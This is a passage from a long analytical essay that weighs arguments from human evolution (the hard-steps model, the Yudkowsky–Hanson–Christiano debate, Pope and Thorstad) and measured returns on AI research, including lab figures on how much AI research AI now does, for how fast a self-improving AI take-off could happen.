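Carter had already answered the oxygen objection in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may have been part of evolution rather than an outside constraint. If it followed from a hard step, such as the origin of cyanobacteria or of sex, the time spent waiting for it should still be counted in the model. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. But they accept that it could have been an improbable geological event, in which case a version of the hard-steps model would still hold. They present their account as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

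Robin Hanson responded in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025 after the final version of their paper appeared. He grants that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he finds it a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between them are similar to one another and to how much longer Earth will be habitable. The argument from the gaps is fairly weak, because people can choose which transitions to count. The time left is a better argument because it involves no such choice. Oxygen could in principle take a hundred million years to build up on a planet, or a hundred billion, and there is no obvious reason for it to take about as long as the Sun keeps the planet habitable.

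Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, found that several models of rising oxygen explain why we appeared towards the end of the Earth's habitable period. In those models, this coincidence in timing depends on our universe's physical constants and would not hold in most of the other universes he considers. That counts against the models only if such universes exist.

Hanson also objects that we see no civilisations spreading through space. If every step up to our own was likely, most of the Great Filter must lie ahead of us, and Mills and colleagues don't say what it might be. Many scientists who search for alien signals aren't troubled by finding none, because they have examined only a tiny part of the sky. But a civilisation that rebuilt whole galaxies would be much easier to notice than a radio signal.

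In 2025 Kipping repeated his analysis using a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. The odds in favour of a fast origin of life rose to about 13 to 1. This weakens the case for counting the origin of life as a hard step, but Kipping's model allows for only one later event. If the origin of life were the first of six hard steps, it would still happen within the first 300 million years on 28% of the planets that completed all six.

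The most direct test would be to look at other planets. Mills and colleagues expect that if the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets will have gases produced by life in their atmospheres. If photosynthesis is the hard step, many planets will have signs of life but few will have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, we should find planets at every stage of the Earth's history, with the most oxygen on the older ones. Astronomers could not tell from oxygen whether the final step to human-level intelligence is hard, so they would also have to find out how many of the old, oxygen-rich planets have signs of technology.

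## Arguments from human evolution to a take-off in AI

Even if human evolution was an improbable accident, it may still be evidence of how quickly minds can improve once the process is under way. Several people have used it to predict how fast AI will advance when AI systems can do AI research. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about what drove the human take-off and whether the same could happen with machines.

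### Improvement from outside and from within

Yudkowsky argues that the process of mutation and selection did not improve as hominids became more intelligent. Even so, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence had needed far more selection than the last. An AI system that does AI research, by contrast, could use each improvement to look for the next one. Yudkowsky reasons that such a system should make accelerating gains, since evolution produced steady gains without getting better at producing them.

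Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer chips. Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, so computers would become infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky claims only that computer speeds would rise faster than the old trend. He doesn't offer the example as a forecast, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

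### How much feedback makes a take-off

How far the trend bends depends on how much ability each extra unit of effort brings. Let *Q* be all the effort that has gone into improving a system so far, and suppose that its ability is

*A* = *Q*^*r*.

The return exponent *r* is the number of times ability doubles when total effort doubles once. With *r* = 0.5, doubling ability takes four times the effort. With *r* = 2, doubling the effort quadruples ability.

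If the effort comes from outside at a constant rate, *Q* grows by the same amount each year. If the system does its own research, the rate of effort depends on its ability. Choosing units so that the two are equal gives

d*Q*/d*t* = *Q*^*r*.

Starting from *Q* = 1, the solutions for three values of *r* are:

- *r* = 0.5: *Q* = (1 + *t*/2)², so *A* = 1 + *t*/2, and ability grows by the same amount each year.
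- *r* = 1: *Q* = e^*t*, so *A* = e^*t*, and ability grows exponentially.
- *r* = 2: *Q* = 1/(1 − *t*), so *A* = 1/(1 − *t*)², and ability grows without bound as *t* approaches 1.

The table compares these results with constant effort from outside, which gives *A* = (1 + *t*)^*r*.

| *r* | Ability at *t* = 0.9, outside effort | Ability at *t* = 0.9, own effort | Ability at *t* = 8, outside effort | Ability at *t* = 8, own effort |
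|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 9 | 2,981 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 100 | 81 | No finite value |

Self-improvement is faster than outside effort for every *r* in the table, so Yudkowsky is right about the direction of the effect. But with *r* = 0.5, ability only grows in a straight line instead of a flattening curve, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last. No real system can reach infinite ability, so an *r* above 1 must eventually fall, but ability could rise very far first.

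The equation also assumes that research needs only ability. If research needs experiments or new chips as well, growth will be slower than the table suggests.

### Why fossils do not reveal *r*

To calculate *r* from human evolution, we would need to know how much ability rose and how much the total selection for intelligence rose. Nobody has a scale for ability, and brain size is a poor substitute. Even if we had such a scale, we are so uncertain about the rise in total selection that *r* could take almost any value.

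Suppose, for illustration, that ability quadrupled over the last six million years. The value of *r* then depends on what share of all the selection for intelligence in our ancestry occurred in that period.

| Share of all selection for intelligence in the last six million years | Growth in *Q* | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | About 138 |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 |
| 75% | 4 times | 1 |
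| 94% | 16 times | 0.5 |

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that selection favoured intelligence equally strongly throughout the roughly 600 million years since the first animal brains, and it gives an absurdly high *r*. The other three shares all look possible and fit the same fossils, but they correspond to unbounded, exponential and steady growth in a self-improving system.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became stronger. He thinks the record could reflect gains in proportion to total selection (*r* = 1), but that only a "baroque" reading of it would give diminishing returns. The table suggests, however, that diminishing returns with an *r* of 0.5 require only that nearly all the selection for intelligence was recent.

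An exponent for natural selection would not be the exponent for AI research either. Yudkowsky connects the two by arguing that each stage should be easier for engineers, who can plan ahead, than it was for natural selection. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the mind of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer over the first stage than the second, and because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture. But he concedes that the second stage could still be relatively hard for engineers, even if both stages were easier for them than for evolution.

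The later history of AI hardly tests this prediction, because language models could write grammatical essays, which *Homo erectus* could not, when robots were much worse than *Homo erectus* at making things by hand.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of changes in the growth rate of a whole economy. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson lists four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He argues that growth was steady between these transitions. If the pattern continues, another transition is likely within the next century or so. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month, compared with about 15 years now.

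This would be a take-off by any ordinary standard. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what would cause it and whether a single project could get far ahead of all others.

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned human brains. Companies could copy a skilled worker as easily as buy another computer, so the supply of labour would grow as fast as the supply of hardware. Yudkowsky thinks this scenario leaves out the most valuable uses of computing power. He expects more from faster, larger or better-designed minds than from more minds of the same kind, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human scientist.

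One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of volunteers on the internet, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its individual members could have, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. AI systems might also combine their efforts better than people do, which would make extra copies more valuable than extra volunteers.

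In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) consider whether one project could pull ahead of the others, using the example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asks whether anyone could have been better placed for runaway improvement. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community.

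Yudkowsky replies that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. Engelbart's tools did not improve his programmers' brains. An AI system that rewrote its own code would have a much more direct feedback loop, although it might still need many small insights.

Humans drove out their closest rivals, whereas farming and industry spread between societies. Hanson attributes this wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily. For example, a farmer could copy a neighbour's plough. AI developers can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so in this respect AI is more like industry than human evolution. A project that kept its improvements secret and advanced quickly enough could still get far ahead.

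Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about method. Hanson favours the "outside view", which means predicting an event from the record of similar events rather than from theories about its details. This works well for questions such as when you will finish your Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky objects that people compare AI with different records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, while someone else chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

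Yudkowsky also borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s a relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down when the policy behind it changed. A growth trend produced by human researchers might also break when machines do the research. This is a good reason not to extend Hanson's series mechanically, and four transitions are too few to support a forecast as precise as a week to a month. Hanson fairly replies that theories are easy to invent and should first be tested on familiar cases, and an exponent like *r* needs that kind of test before anyone relies on it.

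### What was evolution selecting for?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's position as less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. It credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with taking over the case for a gradual take-off in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds".

Christiano explains the human jump by arguing that evolution barely selected for technological ability until late. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". A chimpanzee's success does not depend much on science, technology or accumulated culture. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection did little to favour them. When these abilities became useful in our own lineage, selection quickly favoured the changes. The result looks like a sudden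 jump in intelligence, although the main thing that changed was how much a particular kind of intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage of development. On Christiano's account, they should make the simple changes as soon as they can find them, so a system slightly less able than a human should be only slightly less useful, rather than useless to a company as a chimpanzee would be. AI would then transform the economy before it reached its full abilities. He still expects this to happen very fast. He counts a take-off as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

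Mery and Kawecki's fruit fly experiments fit Christiano's explanation well. The flies quickly evolved to learn well once learning helped them reproduce, so the species already had an unused capacity for improvement. If the same was true of human ancestors, most of the selection for intelligence in our lineage was recent, and human evolution implies a lower *r* than Yudkowsky supposes.

One answer to Christiano is that some simple changes may bring no benefit until they are nearly complete. AI might have thresholds like the one for accurate copying in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations, and developers who judged each system by its current usefulness could miss them. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that evolution must have had simple improvements available and asks why human engineers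 would fail to find them. Engineers can pursue an idea before it is useful, which natural selection can't, but they still overlook some ideas. For years, most AI researchers neglected neural networks, which later became the basis of the field.

Developers can also change what they select for. Companies first trained language models mainly to predict text, and later on tasks such as programming. If a company suddenly put most of its effort into making its systems better at AI research, that ability might jump, even though the company had wanted useful systems from the start. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that developers have already been working hard to improve.

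The dispute may also be narrower than it appears. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even the take-off Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream forecast. Its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

### Culture as a one-time gain

Technology advanced fastest long after human brains reached their present size, and probably while they were shrinking. A change in selection on brains can't easily explain that part of the human take-off, but accumulated knowledge can.

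Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* bases an argument about AI on the claim that evolution worked on two levels. In his account, each animal began learning almost from nothing, took billions of small learning steps during its life, and then died. After all that learning, evolution took a single step by slightly changing the genes of the next generation, and almost everything the animal had learned was lost. Once human ancestors could learn from one another, each generation could start from what the last one knew, so progress was bound to speed up dramatically.

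Developers avoid this waste when they train AI. They adjust a network's connections directly and build on the result instead of starting over after each adjustment. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that our ancestors took so long to accumulate. If the human jump came from fixing a defect in how evolution worked, we should not expect AI to make the same jump, because its training doesn't have that defect.

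Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He accepted that humans had crossed important thresholds, but doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way across them. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and spend years teaching each new scientist what others already know. AI systems might copy skills directly to each other and run thousands of copies of the best researcher.

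He also raised the obvious objection that the first 1% of knowledge-sharing may be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand people who could share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who could share none, but a thousand who shared everything might not outdo a hundred million who shared a little. He responded by asking why the printing press seems to have brought such large gains if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit.

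Some AI systems may also have a version of the defect that Pope describes. A system that solves a problem but loses the solution when the task ends is in much the same position as an animal without culture. A reliable way to pass such discoveries on to every other copy of the system could bring a sudden gain. The size of the gain would depend on how much the systems discover that isn't already in their training data.

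Pope's argument substantially weakens the human jump as evidence for a jump in AI, but it has less force against the feedback in the growth equation. Human culture gives AI a head start, but once systems have learned what people already know, further progress requires new knowledge. If AI systems can produce that knowledge and use it to improve themselves, the result again depends on *r*.

### Thorstad's objections

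In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies that we have good reason to expect it to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad first stresses how much growth a take-off would require. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is actually about 8 billion.

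#### Harder ideas

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because research effort increased hugely. Thorstad adds that better researchers would still face this problem, because it comes from the subject they study.

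This is good evidence against any model in which constant effort produces exponential progress. Bostrom's model bases this assumption on progress in chips. Yudkowsky's illustration, in which researchers work at a constant speed, has the same weakness if the number of researchers was growing.

But ideas can become harder to find even when *r* is well above 1. With *r* = 2, quadrupling ability takes one unit of effort at first, when *Q* goes from 1 to 2, then two units the next time and four the time after that. Each gain takes twice as much effort as the last, but the researchers are four times as able, so it takes half as long. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. Examples of falling productivity can't show on their own whether ability rises quickly enough to make up for it.

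#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Improving hardware also requires mining materials, building factories and generating energy, none of which AI could make thousands of times faster overnight.

Yudkowsky answers that a sensible researcher invests in whatever is holding progress back. He also argues that most laboratories close at night because their staff need sleep, which suggests that thinking is usually the scarcest resource. Particle accelerators and large telescopes run around the clock, so faster thinking would help those fields less. This reply shows that bottlenecks differ between fields, but not that AI research has none. Once machines did the thinking, equipment that used to stand idle could become the bottleneck.

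Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing more of them together creates problems with energy and heat. Yudkowsky thinks the limits on thinking are much further away. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he estimates that, without exotic computers, a mind could run a million times as fast as a human one, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Physical limits must eventually end growth, but a take-off could be over long before it reached them.

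#### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

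Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess players are ranked by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. We need a measure of how much faster a system can do AI research, and neither scale provides one.

More computing power is also only one way to improve a system. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. The newer program was rated about 500 points higher and used about a fifth as many operations per second, so better software more than made up for weaker hardware.

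Thorstad's objections make it unreasonable to take explosive growth for granted and expose gaps in Bostrom's case. But they don't justify his claim that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Most of them are reasons to expect *r* to be low or to fall eventually, which leaves open whether it starts above 1 and how long it stays there.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Moravec's argument from evolution, which the philosopher David Chalmers also made, is more modest because it concerns only whether engineers can build human-level AI. Such AI could be feasible and still improve slowly. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could run an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer.

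In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would need to be. They allowed 10^24 neurons for all the insects alive at one time, and ten times as many for animals in general. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model and over a million in a realistic one, and still simpler or more detailed models widen the range further. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, they concluded, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (The inputs they list seem to give a lower limit nearer 10^34.)

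The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so even a century of progress at that rate would have fallen just short of the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution selects for many traits besides intelligence, such as immunity, keeps producing mutations that are reliably lethal, and can get stuck at a local optimum. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests in a simple virtual world. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the argument remained undecided. Later forecasters treated the computation needed to replay evolution as a rough upper limit on what developing AI would require. Ajeya Cotra included it among six biological benchmarks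 in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

AI has advanced without anyone coming close to replaying evolution. Developers instead trained neural networks on human writing and other data, and the resulting systems now match or beat human experts on many tests of mathematics and programming. Supercomputers passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude below the 2012 range. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations in total. A year at 10^31 operations per second, the low end of the 2012 range, would take about 3 × 10^38 operations, hundreds of billions of times as many.

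Moravec and Chalmers were therefore right to expect a great deal from engineers. But the engineers' success doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve, because they started with a vast amount of text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved.

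## Measured returns to AI in AI research

AI research leaves better records than evolution, whose fossils are not enough to recover *r*. Researchers can estimate how fast software has improved, how much work went into improving it and, recently, how much of that work AI does. These figures describe the process that a take-off in AI would depend on. They are still rough, and some of the most important are companies' measurements of themselves.

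### Estimating *r* from human research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. All further progress would have to come from better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools built around a model. They apply the *r* from the growth equation to software, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

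We can estimate *r* before AI does any research, because ideas also get harder for human researchers to find. We divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency on large problems, measured by the computing power needed, has grown by 28% per year across algorithms of all kinds. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% per year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure.

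They put more weight on image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
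| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari-style tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling of software would take 19% longer than the one before, and at 2.4 it would take a third less time. The best available estimate is therefore compatible with both a slowdown and a take-off.

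Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards for two things they leave out. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and this might double *r*. New capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and they account for much of the gap between the best guess and 1.

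The number of authors is also a crude measure of effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. And the estimates are about the cost of training a model, whereas a laboratory can employ more automated researchers only if models become cheaper to run. This second problem seems less serious. In OpenAI's own analysis of image recognition, efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. (OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT.)

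A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the process in more detail but draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so it is not an independent measurement of *r*.

### When the chips stop multiplying

The larger problem is that computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for those experiments.

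Suppose that researchers and computing power contribute equally to research effort, so that doubling only one multiplies effort by √2. Both triple every year, and so does software efficiency. Someone who counts only the researchers will find an *r* of 1. But if AI multiplied the researchers while computing power stayed fixed, each doubling of researchers would bring only half a doubling of software efficiency, and the relevant *r* would be 0.5.

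Eth and Davidson make a similar correction and lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. They also give reasons why the correction might not need to be larger. One is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, but the figure of 0.5 in the example above already includes this effect, because it was also present in the years the estimates come from. Their other reasons are better because they concern what automated researchers might do differently. A huge supply of them could check every experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

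Critics have focused on whether this would be enough. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace experiments from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that new training methods have helped large models much more than small ones, and estimate that efficiency has risen 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no gain until someone had enough chips to use it, and a software-only take-off would stall. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for other methods, though nobody knows whether they would have found them.

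Training time is a further obstacle, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay a take-off rather than prevent it, if a laboratory used part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. But using part of each gain to save time leaves less of the gain to improve the model, so *r* has to be comfortably above 1 for this to work.

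The forecast depends heavily on *r*, though perhaps less in the first year than we might expect. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over all research. With *r* = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With *r* = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows further. Eth and Davidson hesitantly estimate a 30–60% probability that progress would accelerate with chips held fixed.

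### A threshold for today's systems

AI doesn't have to do all the research for feedback to matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether better AI already speeds up research enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when

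*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale. It takes *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each been growing roughly threefold per year. It estimates from the historical relationship between computing power and scores that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

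The remaining term is the research effort a laboratory gains from each extra point. If seven points roughly tripled research effort, the next threefold gain in efficiency would come as quickly as the last, even with ideas getting harder to find. That is roughly 15% more research effort per point, and anything above that would make progress accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To keep progress from slowing, it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

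Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The engineers were very probably too optimistic, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor when much of it consists of experiments. Correcting for either would lower the figure, which is already below the threshold.

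This is the best answer so far, but it is less reassuring than it looks because 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19% each. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has probably been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of this rate differ widely. The table varies only this rate and keeps the other original assumptions.

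| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The last row uses a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers every stage of development. If that estimate is right, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold per year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster while efficiency grows at the same rate, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

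In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a take-off either, because AI might speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process alone could never make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a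 computer can check the result with little computing power, as when making existing code run faster, and least where testing an idea takes a large training run.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the share of AI research that AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic built an index on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement.

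At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it had reached level 5, where, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

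Part of this steep rise may come from how the scale works. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when people stop directing it closely and start supervising it. If many tasks were already close to level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to that level.

The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole would then be finished only 1.35 times as fast. The rest has probably sped up too, but we can't tell by how much from the share that Claude leads.

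Anthropic designed this index and applied it to its own internal records, including Slack messages. It plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check such figures. Until those checks are done, nobody outside the company can tell whether the choice of tasks or the ratings bias the result upward or downward.

OpenAI has released figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The median researcher used almost no paid computing for agents in February 2026, about $150 worth per day in June, and about $600 worth per day in late August. Willison guesses that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the figures measure spending, and research progress may not have grown in proportion.

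METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. Both figures could be right, since the groups and tools differed, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, raises this problem with the company's survey evidence. It also criticises the company for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

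Tests of particular skills show that the gains vary greatly with the kind of work. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, yet they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better decision about what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models it released in 2025. If a model matches people at this, its "lack of taste" is a weaker bottleneck than many researchers supposed, although choosing the next step in a project that someone else has designed is easier than deciding which project to begin.

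### Where the extra code goes

Code is the output that has grown most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. Even by the engineers' generous estimate, their productivity rose by only about half as much. Some of the additional code may be longer than necessary, or do things that nobody would have bothered with when code took more work to write.

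More importantly, writing code is only one stage of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was producing much more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that Thorstad's bottleneck objection relies on.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four for writing code, two for review and four for experiments. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks, making it about 1.5 times as fast overall. If AI then takes over the review and does that eight times as fast too, the project takes four and three quarter weeks, four of which are spent on experiments. Each time AI speeds up one stage, the remaining stages take up a larger share of the total time.

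Laboratories can remove some of these constraints more easily than others. AI can review code if the laboratory trusts it to, but experiments need chips. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Any shortage of chips would therefore affect far more than the final training run, though the estimate doesn't prove that experiments were holding research back.

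To gain from AI, a firm in the wider economy also has to find a use for the additional output and customers who want it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, published in 2026, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey is only weak evidence against a take-off inside the laboratories, because the feedback requires AI that is good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it quite possible for this ability to accelerate while more broadly useful abilities do not.

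### What self-sustaining feedback would look like

Faster progress would not by itself show that the feedback sustains itself, since companies are also hiring researchers and buying chips, which also speeds up progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, because more people work in parallel and share what they find. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue across a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

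The clearest evidence that AI is accelerating AI research would come from a laboratory that kept its staff and computing power constant through several generations of models. If halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance took eight months, then six, then four and a half, the models would probably be the cause. A single shorter interval could be a temporary speed-up. Companies have little reason to freeze their budgets for this test, but if one published its spending on staff, experiments and AI agents, along with the prices it paid, outsiders could estimate how much of any acceleration came from its growing budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of a laboratory's research spending goes to running AI models.

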